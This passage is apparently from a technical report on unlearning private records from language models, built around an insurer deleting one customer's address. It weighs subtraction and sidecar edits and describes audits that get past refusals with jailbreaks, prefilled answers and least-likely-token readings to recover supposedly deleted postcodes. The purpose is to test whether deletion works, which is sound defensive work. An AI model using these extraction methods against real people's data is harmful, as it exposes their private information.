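Sweeney also did little tuning of the three methods. He tried gradient ascent with six combinations of weights but only one learning rate, and NPO and RMU with one setting each. NPO's β was 0.1, which means its updates weaken slowly. For his own method, he chose from 24 candidate settings in each trial, using a rule that favoured a high refusal margin. The experiment is good evidence that gradient ascent with a generic retain set can badly damage refusals, but weaker evidence about how well any of the three methods would do with careful tuning.

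If the insurer has only the finished model, NPO is a better starting point than plain gradient ascent. The insurer should write retain examples that pair requests for many different people's private details with refusals, which it can do even if it has lost the original safety data. It should save the model every few steps so that it can return to a version from before the refusals began to fail. No experiment described here tested this combination, so the insurer would still need to test the result thoroughly.

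### How the order of training changes the result

Even a well-tuned method may work on one model and fail on another that learned the same material in a different order. The linear-model proof by Yu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how the difference grows under gradient ascent. It uses two training stages, each of which fits its own dataset, with a penalty for moving far from the weights it started with:

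stage loss = squared error on the stage's data + μ × ‖θ − θ_previous‖²

One model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other on B and then A. They almost always end up with different weights. Both then take gradient ascent steps on the same forget set. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the correct answers, which are the same for both, and leaves

Δ_t = (I + M) × Δ_(t−1)

Here Δ_t is the difference between the two models' weights after t steps, I is the identity matrix, and M depends only on the forget set's inputs and the step size. Every step therefore enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set. If that part starts at 0.01 and grows by 10 per cent a step, it reaches 1.17 after 50 steps.

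The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. After enough steps,

difference in predictions ≥ (σ² × ‖P × Δ_0‖² / 4m) × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

P × Δ_0 is the part of the starting difference that matters for the forget set, m is the number of test examples, σ measures how strongly those examples reveal that part, and ρ is the positive rate of the exponential growth described earlier. That growth leaves at most one of the two models close to the retrained one.

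The rate is exponential because, with squared error, a larger error produces a larger push. Language models use a different loss, for which the push on a token's score can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues found only steady movement in their simple classifier. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether order matters much in language models.

In the experiments described earlier, Yu and colleagues varied only when each model learned its refusals. They then used gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, to remove those refusals. The forget score below is the fall in the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases after one pass, so a higher score means the model lost more of its refusals.

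| Base model | Gradient ascent, refusals first | Gradient ascent, refusals last | NPO, refusals first | NPO, refusals last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 0.18 | 1.93 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 2.92 | 2.18 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 0.55 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.12 | −0.86 | 0.12 | −0.86 |

Scores can be compared across a row but not down a column, because the 13B and 14B models were trained with half the learning rate. On those two models, gradient ascent and NPO gave almost identical results, as expected from the formula for W when the probabilities have barely changed.

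Refusals learned last were the slowest to disappear, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. It held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. The exceptions were SimNPO on the two Qwen models. On the 14B Qwen model, gradient ascent and NPO even made refusals slightly more likely when the model had learned them last. However, at a high learning rate, the version of the 1.5B Qwen model that had learned refusals last was the slowest to lose them but also the most damaged on the material it was supposed to keep.

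These experiments deliberately removed refusals rather than facts, so applying the results to Keller's case requires an inference. Sweeney's models learned facts first and refusals last, as in Keller's case, and gradient ascent still severely damaged the refusals. The recency effect might suggest that the insurer could remove Keller's facts quickly while the newer refusals resisted, but being hard to unlearn on purpose evidently doesn't protect a refusal from an edit aimed at something else.

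A smaller experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to deletion. They taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 prompts, in six orders, and then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In four orders only that wording became less likely, while in the other two both wordings ended up less likely than the refusal. The refusal came last in two of the orders, as in Keller's case, and those two gave opposite results. Because the experiment used one small model and 40 prompts, it shows only that the order can affect how thoroughly an answer disappears.

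The theorem does not cover methods that use retain data or that change the original training to prepare for deletion. Yu and colleagues also exclude certified methods, which offer formal guarantees but need stronger assumptions or more access to the model or data. RMU uses retain data, as do gradient ascent and NPO with retain terms, so the theorem does not explain the damage in Sweeney's experiment. It also does not rule out methods that take the training history into account. If the insurer still has θ_A and θ_AM, it can use them to estimate what the memory phase changed.

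## Editing the finished model by subtraction and process sidecars

The simplest estimate of what the memory phase changed is the memory update, Δ_M = θ_AM − θ_A. Memory subtraction takes a multiple of it away from the shipped model:

θ_edited = θ_AMS − λ × Δ_M

The engineer chooses λ, and λ = 1 subtracts exactly what the memory phase added. The edit takes seconds because it needs only one subtraction per weight and no training. However, the safety phase ran after the memory phase and may have altered what the subtraction is supposed to remove. A process sidecar is a second correction that estimates this alteration, which requires running the safety phase again.

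### Memory subtraction

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that subtraction can remove a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments until 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted a multiple of the change in weights from the original model. This reduced the original model's toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent on toxic comments eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion. A random change of the same size affected neither measure, so the direction of the subtraction mattered.

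In that experiment, the fine-tuning and the subtraction started from the same model. The insurer would have to subtract from a model that has since been through another training phase.

Subtraction has had mixed results in removing facts or roles. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that adjusts the subtraction for each weight. It beat training-based methods on the harder tests with invented authors, but had little advantage when a 1-billion-weight model had to forget only 1 per cent of those authors. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) tried to remove two of the 15 roles its models had learned to play, by subtracting an update trained on those two alone. The models' wording in the two roles stayed about as close to the training text as before. The paper attributes this to the roles sharing one small LoRA adapter, and the insurer's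 customers could share one too.

Subtracting Δ_M removes every customer's records. To remove only Keller's, the insurer needs an update for her records alone. A common method, described in *Unmerge* (2026), is to fine-tune on the forget set and reverse the sign of the change. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) argue that a finished model gives a noisy estimate of this update because it has already learned the records. Their method, Model State Arithmetic, uses a checkpoint from before the model saw them. The insurer would fine-tune θ_A on Keller's records and subtract a multiple of that change from the shipped model. The computation needed depends on the size of her file rather than the length of the original training.

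Model State Arithmetic often did better than existing methods on three benchmarks, including the one with invented authors. It still worked when the checkpoint came hundreds of billions of tokens before the material to delete, although closer checkpoints worked better. Fine-tuning θ_A on Keller's records shows how they change θ_A, but not how the later safety phase affected that change. For a model with such a phase, the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* therefore overstates the method by describing it as identifying exactly how the data shaped the model. The benchmarks test facts and memorised text, so they provide little evidence about refusals.

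### How the safety phase changes the memory update

Let T stand for the whole safety phase, treated as a function that takes starting weights and returns the weights after the last training step. If the examples, their order, the random seeds and the settings are all fixed, the same starting weights always give the same result. Then

θ_AMS = T(θ_AM) = T(θ_A + Δ_M)

θ_AS = T(θ_A)

Subtracting Δ_M from the shipped model would give θ_AS if the safety phase moved every starting point by the same amount. In general it doesn't, and the error after subtracting at λ = 1 is exactly the difference between two safety updates:

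(θ_AMS − Δ_M) − θ_AS = (change made by T from θ_AM) − (change made by T from θ_A)

Subtraction therefore leaves θ_A with safety training meant for a model that had Keller's address.

Sweeney approximates this error with calculus. If Δ_M is small, then

θ_AMS = θ_AS + DT(θ_A)Δ_M + second-order terms

The derivative DT(θ_A) is a table of how much each final weight changes when each starting weight changes slightly. Multiplying it by Δ_M gives the transported direction, which is the memory update as it appears after safety training. Plain subtraction assumes that the transported direction equals Δ_M.

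A single gradient step can change the direction of the memory update. Suppose the memory phase raised the first weight by 1 and left the second unchanged, and that this raises the slope of the safety loss for the first weight by 2 and lowers it for the second by 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step leaves the first weight's change 0.2 lower and the second's 0.5 higher than the same step would have without the memory phase. The memory update (1, 0) has become (0.8, 0.5), so part of it is now in a weight that the memory phase didn't change.

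The same numbers can stand for an entire safety phase on a model with only two weights:

- θ_A = (1, 0.5) and Δ_M = (1, 0), so θ_AM = (2, 0.5)
- safety-only model: θ_AS = (2, 1)
- transported direction: (0.8, 0.5)
- second-order term, or curvature: (0.05, −0.02)

The shipped model is the sum of the last three, (2.85, 1.48). Subtracting λΔ_M changes only the first weight, because the second entry of Δ_M is zero. The best choice, λ = 0.85, gives (2, 1.48), which is 0.48 from the safety-only model. Subtracting the transported direction instead gives (2.05, 0.98), which is about 0.05 from the safety-only model.

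### Estimating the correction

The sidecar, R, is the difference between the transported direction and the memory update. In the example it is (0.8, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0.5). Sweeney gives it a coefficient of its own, γ:

θ_edited = θ_AMS − λ × Δ_M − γ × R

Setting γ to 0 gives plain subtraction, and setting both coefficients to 1 subtracts the transported direction.

Computing DT(θ_A) in full is impractical for a language model, so Sweeney estimates the product from two runs of the safety phase, with starting points on opposite sides of θ_A:

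transported direction ≈ (T(θ_A + Δ_M) − T(θ_A − Δ_M)) / 2

The company already has the result of the first run, because T(θ_A + Δ_M) is the shipped model. The second run starts from θ_A − Δ_M. θ_A never learned the secrets, and subtracting the memory update from it tends to make them even less likely than they would be by guessing. In the two-weight example, this run starts at (0, 0.5) and ends at (1.25, 0.48). Half the difference between the shipped model and this endpoint is (0.8, 0.5), as required.

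The full procedure is as follows:

1. Compute Δ_M from the saved checkpoints.
2. Run the original safety phase from θ_A − Δ_M, with the same examples, order, seeds and settings.
3. Take half the difference between the shipped model and the new one, and subtract Δ_M to get R.
4. Make 24 edited models, using every pair of λ from 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 with γ from −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
5. On validation prompts, discard any edit that leaves the secrets too detectable (an AUC above 0.60), scores below 0.90 on skill retention, or prefers the refusing answer in fewer than 99 per cent of cases.
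6. Of the rest, choose the edit whose refusal margin exceeds the shipped model's by the most. If several tie, choose the one that changes the weights least.

The search doesn't use θ_AS or the test prompts. The second step needs the detailed training trace so that the new run can use the same order of examples. Otherwise, the difference in step 3 would mix the effect of the memory phase with the effect of the new order.

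### The theorems and their assumptions

Sweeney proves that, with the exact transported direction, the edit at λ = γ = 1 has an error of at most

(L/2) × ‖Δ_M‖²

where L limits how quickly the derivative of T changes. Halving the memory update cuts this bound to a quarter. Estimating the direction from two runs adds an error that grows with the cube of the update's length.

He also proves that subtraction alone can't do as well if the safety phase turns the memory update far enough. For any λ, the error of plain subtraction is at least

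‖part of R at right angles to Δ_M‖ − (L/2) × ‖Δ_M‖²

In the example, the part at right angles has length 0.5. The formula gives a minimum error of 0.446 when we use the curvature term's actual length, 0.054, instead of its upper limit. The actual error was 0.48. Choosing a better λ can't remove this error, because changing λ moves the model only along Δ_M.

These results assume that the training trace is fixed and that the losses are smooth near θ_A. They also assume that a small change in the starting weights would not change the steps at which the software clips, or shortens, an overlong gradient. AdamW, the optimiser in the experiments, divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so that average must stay above zero for every trained weight. The derivative must account for AdamW's running averages as well as the weights, and Sweeney works out this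 calculation step by step.

The theorems describe small memory updates, but the procedure uses the whole of Δ_M. Whether Δ_M is small enough for the theorems to apply depends on the model and the data. Sweeney acknowledges this and relies on experiments to show that the method works with the full update. His tables give neither the size of the turned component nor the distance between any edited model and θ_AS, so they don't directly test the prediction that the sidecar brings the weights closer to the standard.

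To first order, λ = γ = 1 already recovers θ_AS, so letting the second coefficient, γ, differ from λ can reduce only the smaller, second-order error. A further theorem gives conditions under which it does, including positive curvature in the directions searched. Only three of the eight trials examined met the curvature condition.

### Gains over plain subtraction

Sweeney tested the procedure on the made-up secrets and small models described in the previous section. He compared the chosen edit with the best plain subtraction, selected by the same rule from the four candidates with γ = 0. The table gives the average gain in refusal closure on held-out prompts.

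| Model | Gain in the first trials | 95% interval | Gain in trials with new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | +0.438 (20 trials) | 0.383 to 0.490 | +0.402 (20 trials) |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | +0.347 (20 trials) | 0.273 to 0.435 | +0.323 (20 trials) |
| Llama-3.2 1B | +0.334 (20 trials) | 0.289 to 0.379 | +0.235 (20 trials) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.283 (11 trials) | 0.174 to 0.433 | not run |
| Qwen3 8B | not run | – | +0.354 (10 trials) |

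The sidecar edit had higher closure in all 60 trials on the three main models, all 11 on the 9B model and all 70 with new seeds. The protocol was fixed before the trials with new seeds, but the number of trials was then increased, and each change was documented. The gain on Llama fell below the interval from the first trials, so the effect there is probably smaller than it first appeared.

The sidecar improved refusals without making deletion much weaker. On the three main models, both plain subtraction and the sidecar left the secrets nearly undetectable, and their average AUCs differed by at most 0.034. In 18 of 20 trials on the 1.5B model, for every plain subtraction, the search included a sidecar edit that was at least as good on both secrecy and refusals. The same was true in 12 of 20 trials on the 0.5B model and 15 of 20 on Llama. The sidecar was also better in all five trials with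 records that resembled personal profiles.

The sidecar's unbroken run of wins is less informative than the size of its gain. Sweeney groups the first 60 trials into 15 blocks and calculates that, if each method were equally likely to win a block, the sidecar would win all 15 about once in 33,000 attempts. But the two methods did not start on equal terms. The 24 candidates include the four plain subtractions, and the search picks the candidate with the highest refusal margin on the validation prompts, so its choice always matches or beats the best subtraction on those prompts. Winning on the test prompts mainly shows that the margins carry over from one set of prompts to another.

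It is hard to say how much this gain matters to users without the raw margins. Suppose the shipped model has a margin of 2.0 and the safety-only model 2.5, as in the earlier example. A gain of 0.35 in closure then adds 0.175 to the margin, which multiplies the odds of the refusing answer over the complying one by about 1.2. If the two models' margins differed by 5, the same gain would multiply those odds by nearly six.

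### How much the theory explains

To test whether the gain came mainly from subtracting the transported direction, Sweeney restricted the search to edits where γ equals λ, which subtract only a multiple of that direction. The original grid has only two such edits, so Sweeney also tried 24 evenly spaced values to match the number of candidates in the full search. The full search still did better in every trial, by 0.202 on the 0.5B model, 0.305 on the 1.5B model and 0.243 on Llama.

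He presents this as evidence for the second coefficient. It also leaves little for the first-order theory to explain. Subtracting his reported averages from one another gives the gain of each search over plain subtraction:

| Model | Full search, 24 candidates | γ = λ, 2 candidates | γ = λ, 24 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | +0.438 | +0.236 | +0.236 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | +0.347 | −0.017 | +0.042 |
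| Llama-3.2 1B | +0.334 | −0.047 | +0.091 |

Subtracting the transported direction accounts for about half the gain on the smallest model. It accounts for about an eighth on the 1.5B model and about a quarter on Llama, even with six times as many candidates as plain subtraction.

The search also chose coefficients far from those the theory suggests. For a small memory update, the best pair should lie near λ = γ = 1. In the two-weight example, λ = 1.04 and γ = 0.96 would recover θ_AS exactly. On the 1.5B model, the search chose γ = 2 in 14 of the first 20 trials and γ = −0.5 in the other six. With new seeds, it chose 2 in seven trials and −0.5 in 13. On the 8B model, it chose 2 in three of ten trials and −0.5 in the other seven. All 50 choices were at one end of the range. When Sweeney extended the range to 5 on the 0.5B model, the search chose 2.5.

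Both ends are poor choices in the two-weight example:

| Edit | λ | γ | Edited weights | Distance from θ_AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain subtraction | 0.85 | 0 | (2.00, 1.48) | 0.48 |
| Transported direction | 1 | 1 | (2.05, 0.98) | 0.05 |
| Upper end of the range | 1.25 | 2 | (2.00, 0.48) | 0.52 |
| Lower end of the range | 0.75 | −0.5 | (2.00, 1.73) | 0.73 |

At γ = 2 the edit overcorrects by about as much as subtraction undercorrects, and at γ = −0.5 it makes the error larger. The same happens in a model of any size if second-order effects are small. If the chosen edits are close to θ_AS, those effects must be large, and the theorems are then of little use.

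Sweeney attributes the split to curvature that differs from trial to trial, and he doesn't claim that γ follows a general rule. A simpler explanation is that the search selects for a high refusal margin rather than similarity to θ_AS. Large steps along R in either direction may raise the margin for reasons unrelated to undoing the memory phase. The search also sets no upper limit, so it could choose a model that refuses more readily than θ_AS. The insurer could then end up with a model that won't discuss back-surgery claims.

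Replacing R with another direction that strengthens refusals, such as the safety update θ_AMS − θ_AM, could help separate these explanations and would need no extra training. If the same search did as well with that direction, little of the gain would be due to the sidecar. Sweeney acknowledges that his 24-candidate control does not rule out other directions.

### Trimming the memory update

TIES and DARE are alternatives that need less compute and drop part of the memory update before subtracting it. Both come from model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models into one.

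Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found that most of the changes made by fine-tuning hardly matter. Keeping only the largest 20 per cent of them gave results comparable to keeping them all. Their method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** Set the smaller changes in each model's update to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the increases and decreases across the models and adopt the direction with the larger total.
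3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that go in that direction.

The second step of TIES resolves sign conflicts between updates, so it does nothing when there is only one update, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes in another setting. For deletion, TIES therefore subtracts only the largest changes. If the update is (0.9, −0.05, 0.02, −0.6, 0.1) and the engineer keeps the largest 40 per cent of entries by magnitude, TIES subtracts (0.9, 0, 0, −0.6, 0).

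DARE keeps a random subset of the changes and enlarges them so that the total stays the same on average. If it keeps each change with probability d, it divides the kept changes by d. With d = 0.5, it drops about half the changes and doubles the rest.

Sweeney tested TIES and DARE on five trials with the 1.5B model. He kept 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the changes, combined each with the four values of λ, and applied the same selection rule. The sidecar outperformed both in every trial, by an average of 0.354 over TIES and 0.469 over DARE. DARE did no better than plain subtraction, but TIES beat plain subtraction in all five trials, by an average of 0.110.

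By these figures, the sidecar beat plain subtraction by about 0.46 in the five trials, so trimming achieved almost a quarter of that gain without extra training. Sweeney reads the comparison as support for his theorem that subtraction is incomplete. But the theorem covers only multiples of the whole update. Trimming changes the update's direction, so the proof doesn't rule out that a trimmed copy comes closer to the transported direction.

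### The case against the extra safety run

A company that can do the sidecar's extra safety run could usually produce θ_AS instead, which requires neither a search over 24 candidates nor access to θ_AM.

The edit's formula makes the comparison starker. The following version doesn't appear in Sweeney's paper, but it follows from his definitions if one substitutes the two-run estimate for R and collects terms:

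θ_edited = (1 − γ/2) × T(θ_A + Δ_M) + (γ/2) × T(θ_A − Δ_M) + (γ − λ) × Δ_M

At λ = γ = 1 the last term vanishes, and the edit is the average of two safety-trained models, one started with the memory update added and the other with it subtracted. In the two-weight example, (2.85, 1.48) and (1.25, 0.48) average to (2.05, 0.98). Averaging cancels most of the update's effect, so it estimates the model that the safety phase would produce from the midpoint, θ_A. Running the safety phase from θ_A produces that model directly.

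Sweeney argues for editing in place because a retrained model would not share the shipped model's data order, the way its optimiser's state developed or its integration into later systems. Data order is a weak reason, because he defines θ_AS as the result of the same examples in the same order. The optimiser's state did develop differently from θ_AM's, but he gives no evidence that users benefit from that difference, which comes partly from the records the company wants to delete.

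Integration is a more practical concern. A company may have tested its software against the particular habits of the shipped model and may want to keep them. Yet at γ = 2 the coefficient of the shipped model in the formula is zero, and the edit becomes

θ_edited = T(θ_A − Δ_M) + (2 − λ) × Δ_M

That happened in 14 of the first 20 trials on the 1.5B model and in seven of the 20 with new seeds. In those trials the result was the newly trained model plus 0.5 to 1.25 times the memory update. The shipped model contributed only through Δ_M, which the company computes from earlier checkpoints. But at γ = −0.5, the shipped model has a coefficient of 1.25, so the edit does build on it. Sweeney's argument depends on whether the edits behave more like the shipped model than θ_AS does, but he doesn't report this for either kind of edit.

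A company might also have trained the shipped model further, for instance on a new line of insurance, and want to keep that work. It could subtract Δ_M and R from the later model, or rerun the safety phase from θ_A and add the later change in weights to the result. The second method adds that change to θ_AS itself, while the first only estimates θ_AS. Neither method accounts for how the later training depended on the memory phase, and the experiments didn't test either.

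### Other limits and open questions

In the main experiments, the edits apply to the numbers inside a LoRA adapter rather than to the full weights. LoRA multiplies two grids of numbers to produce its correction, so subtracting from the grids gives a different result from subtracting from the correction itself. For example, the correction to a single weight might be 1 × 1 = 1 after the skill phase, 3 × 2 = 6 after the memory phase and 4 × 3 = 12 in the shipped model. Subtracting the memory phase's changes to the two factors, 2 and 1, leaves 2 × 2 = 4. Subtracting its change to the correction, 5, leaves 7. Ilharco and colleagues worked on model weights directly. Sweeney doesn't compare the two kinds of subtraction, so part of the sidecar's advantage may come from being tested against a weak form of subtraction. An insurer that merged its adapter into the model would also need the separate adapter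 files to follow his procedure.

Sweeney lists several questions as open:

- deletions from more than one source;
- models that go through safety training repeatedly;
- determined attempts to extract the secrets;
- adapters of higher rank than 8.

The first two apply directly to an insurer that receives new deletion requests every month and updates its refusals between requests. The third matters for any claim that Keller's address is gone. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes robustness and guarantees of forgetting as unsettled for all methods that manipulate weights this way.

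Sweeney ran the trials with new seeds himself. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply to it. Repeating it would be cheap, since he estimates that the reported experiments used $60 to $80 of rented computing, and he provides the code and the generators for the synthetic data. The most useful additions would be the distance of each edit from θ_AS, the raw refusal margins, and a comparison with using θ_AS itself.

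Until someone produces that evidence, the insurer has little reason to choose the sidecar over a rerun from θ_A. If it has lost the safety examples and has to use subtraction, it could try both the plain and the trimmed version and choose between them using newly written refusal prompts. A short round of refusal training could then repair some of the damage, but the company would need to test again for Keller's address afterwards.

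## Testing whether the facts are gone

The insurance company has to check that Keller's data is gone before it releases the new model, whether it edits its assistant or reruns the safety phase. Some tests detect only what an ordinary user would see, while others find traces that someone could exploit only with access to the weights. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the tester needs | What a pass supports |
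|---|---|---|
| Direct questions and paraphrases | A chat window | People who ask similar questions are unlikely to get the fact |
| Ranking against decoys | The probability of chosen answers | Someone with a list of candidates can't use the model to pick out the true one |
| Inspection of output probabilities | The probability of every possible next token | Nobody can rebuild the fact by reading off the model's most or least likely tokens |
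| Retests after compression or further fine-tuning | The weights | The particular changes tested don't bring the fact back |

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes three outcomes that these tests help distinguish. In the first, behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the data under normal prompting but may still hold it. In the second, the knowledge is weaker but still present. In the third, true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained without the data. The survey puts most gradient-based methods in the first group and calls true forgetting an open challenge for large language models. No set of tests can prove true forgetting, because an untried attack may still recover the data.

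The tests also need two models for comparison. The shipped model, θ_AMS, holds Keller's address, so a ranking test that can't detect the address there is too weak to clear the new model. The skill checkpoint, θ_A, was never trained on her file, so its results show how much a model can guess. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 100 people's email addresses that weren't in its training data. It got 13 right, probably because email addresses often resemble their owners' names. Counting every correct answer as a leak would have failed that model, even though it had none of those addresses to delete.

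### Why a refusal is not evidence of forgetting

θ_AMS refuses to say where Keller lives although her address is still in its weights. An "I don't know" sounds more like forgetting, but engineers can train a model to give that answer too, and several unlearning methods do exactly this.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as replacing the old answer with a refusal. In one version, the model writes a refusal tailored to each question and is then trained to give it. *Unlearning That Lasts* trains the model towards the words "No idea", but deletion scored just as well on its test when the target was "Don't know that". The wording of such a reply therefore reflects the engineer's choice of target and gives no information about what the model still holds.

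Wording and probability can give very different pictures of whether a fact is gone. *Editing as Unlearning* describes an attempt to remove 40 general-knowledge facts from a Llama 2 model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the true ones was 0.08 after one editing method and 0.65 after another. Judged by wording, the first method had worked and the second had mostly failed, but the paper's measure of the correct answer's probability was 0.35 for both.

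*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports preliminary experiments suggesting that training a model to answer "I don't know" mostly links that phrase to certain patterns in the question. A question that avoids those patterns could still get the old answer.

The clearest evidence comes from an audit by Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on four differently worded questions about each fact, then tried to remove some of the facts with five unlearning methods.

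Preference optimisation, one of the five methods, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with phrases such as "I don't know". To get past those phrases, the auditors supplied the start of the real answer, for example "Emma Harris's year of birth is", and let the model continue only with characters that fit the format. The model correctly completed that sentence with 1980. The table gives the average error, where 0 means the auditors recovered everything. For birth years, an error of 20 years or more counts as 1.

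| Fact | DeepSeek-7B, direct question | DeepSeek-7B, answer started | Qwen3-8B, direct question | Qwen3-8B, answer started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Birth year | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.03 on birth years means being off by about seven months on average. The model had learned to decline the question but still retained the answer almost intact.

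*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* reports a similar result. With the part of its method that suppresses knowledge switched off, the model still refused reliably but did worse on a test that forced it to choose an answer. The insurer should count refusals to check whether the model refuses, but use other measurements to decide whether Keller's address is gone.

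### Direct questions and paraphrases

Direct questions are still worth asking, because a model that fails them isn't fit for release. The tester should vary the wording, put irrelevant text before the question, try known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and write the start of the model's answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* used all four techniques. Even when the testers seeded the reply with the deleted answer, a model treated with the paper's own method gave that answer in only 1.67 per cent of cases.

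Many tests take only the most likely token at each step, which gives one fixed reply per question. A public assistant usually picks tokens partly at random, so its users see less likely replies too. If "14 Mill Lane" appears in 1 per cent of replies, one reply will probably miss it, but 300 independent replies have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once.

The test should include some question wordings that the person who made the edit has not seen. An engineer who adjusts the settings until none of 50 known questions produces an address learns mainly how the model responds to those 50.

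### Ranking the secret among decoys

A ranking test can detect a fact that the model never writes out. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to the true answer to a question and to several false ones, then ranks the answers by probability. Sweeney ranked each canary against 31 decoys. If the model has retained nothing about the canary, it is equally likely to land in any of the 32 places, so it comes first about 3 per cent of the time.

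The usual summary is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that the secret scores higher than a randomly chosen decoy. For one secret it is

AUC = (32 − rank) / 31

First place gives 1, last place gives 0, and the average over many secrets should be close to 0.5 if the model knows nothing.

A low AUC is easily mistaken for very good forgetting. Suppose the average is 0.1. The secrets then score below nine tenths of the decoys, which a model without any information about them would not produce. Anyone who notices can turn the list upside down and get an AUC of 0.9. Sweeney therefore reports the calibrated secret AUC,

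calibrated AUC = max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

which treats 0.1 and 0.9 as equally revealing.

Calibration doesn't help if the model ranks some secrets at the top and others at the bottom. If half rank first and half rank last, the average is exactly 0.5, and so is the calibrated value, although an attacker would need only two guesses per secret. Calibrating each secret separately would catch this, but with 31 decoys it would raise the baseline, which is the average for a model that retains nothing about the secrets, from 0.5 to 0.76. Counting how many secrets rank first and how many rank last is simpler.

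Choosing good decoys matters as much as getting the arithmetic right. If Keller lives in a small town and the decoys are streets in distant cities, even θ_A may rank her address near the top. Real streets in her town with plausible house numbers would be better decoys.

A high rank does more harm when there are fewer possible answers. Sweeney's canaries have about 3 × 10^16 possible values, so an attacker who could pick the right one out of 32 would still have to find a list that contained it. There are only eight blood types, so an attacker can try them all. Keller's address is closer to the blood type, because anyone can get a list of the streets in her town.

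### What 0.60 and 0.54 leave open

The edits chosen under Sweeney's validation limit of 0.60 had a calibrated AUC of about 0.54 on the test prompts.

He doesn't say whether the 0.60 limit applies to the raw or the calibrated AUC. If it applies to the raw AUC, an edit that pushed every secret to the bottom of the ranking would pass with a value near 0. The calibrated test results suggest the chosen edits didn't do this overall, but a company copying the rule should require a raw AUC between 0.40 and 0.60.

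Even a calibrated limit of 0.60 is generous, because the average AUC can stay below it when a few people are badly exposed. If k of 64 secrets always rank first and the others are at chance, the average is 0.5 + k/128. Twelve fully exposed secrets would give 0.594, which passes, and five would give 0.539, which matches the reported result.

Complete deletion might also produce the same result. A calibrated AUC can't fall below 0.5, so random variation can only raise it. If a model knows nothing about 64 secrets, the average AUC varies by about 0.037 from one trial to the next, and the calibrated value is about 0.53. With 32 secrets it would be about 0.54.

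An AUC of 0.54 is therefore compatible with no leak and with five completely exposed secrets in every trial. Counting how many secrets rank first would help tell these cases apart, because chance alone would put about two of 64 first and five exposed secrets would raise the total to about seven. The AUC of the safety-only model θ_AS on the same secrets would also help, but Sweeney's tables don't include it. His results also don't cover attackers who do more than rank candidates.

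### Reading the secret from the bottom of the list

Hu and colleagues' audit shows that the concern about low AUCs applies in practice. Three of the five methods they tested were forms of gradient ascent: the plain version, one that also trained on a retain set, and one with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. All three looked effective when the auditors asked direct questions. The model trained with the penalty printed a run of sixes, sevens and eights when asked for one invented person's postcode.

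The auditors then supplied the start of the answer and took the *least* likely letter or digit at each position, using the alternating letters and digits of Canadian postcodes to decide which type to pick. This produced N5J2E7, the correct postcode. Across the forget set, the same procedure recovered nearly 97 per cent of the postcodes from that model.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it can make the correct character less likely than every other character that fits. Someone can then recover the secret by choosing the least likely of these characters. In one experiment, this method grew more accurate as unlearning went on, even though direct answers grew less accurate, so training longer as a precaution would have made the secret easier to recover.

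A control supports this explanation. The auditors also fine-tuned a model on everything except the forget set. Reading postcodes from that model's least likely characters did no better than chance, so the recovered postcodes must have come from training on that set.

The 97 per cent score counts correct characters instead of whole postcodes, and it rests on 30 distinct characters because the postcode test covered five people. The procedure also requires the probability of each possible next token, which is available to anyone who obtains the weights but not to a customer who sees only finished replies.

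The facts were harder to recover after NPO, as its weakening updates would suggest. NPO hid them less completely from direct questions, with an error of 0.55 on birth years, but the simple readings recovered little more. A search that kept many candidate postcodes still found ones closer to the correct postcode than the same number of random guesses, so some information remained.

Some gradient-ascent settings also withstood the audit, but they damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. With one high learning rate, the auditors recovered nothing, but the model could answer almost no questions about the people whose facts should have been retained. The insurer should therefore consider a clean audit together with the model's scores on retained material.

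### Compression

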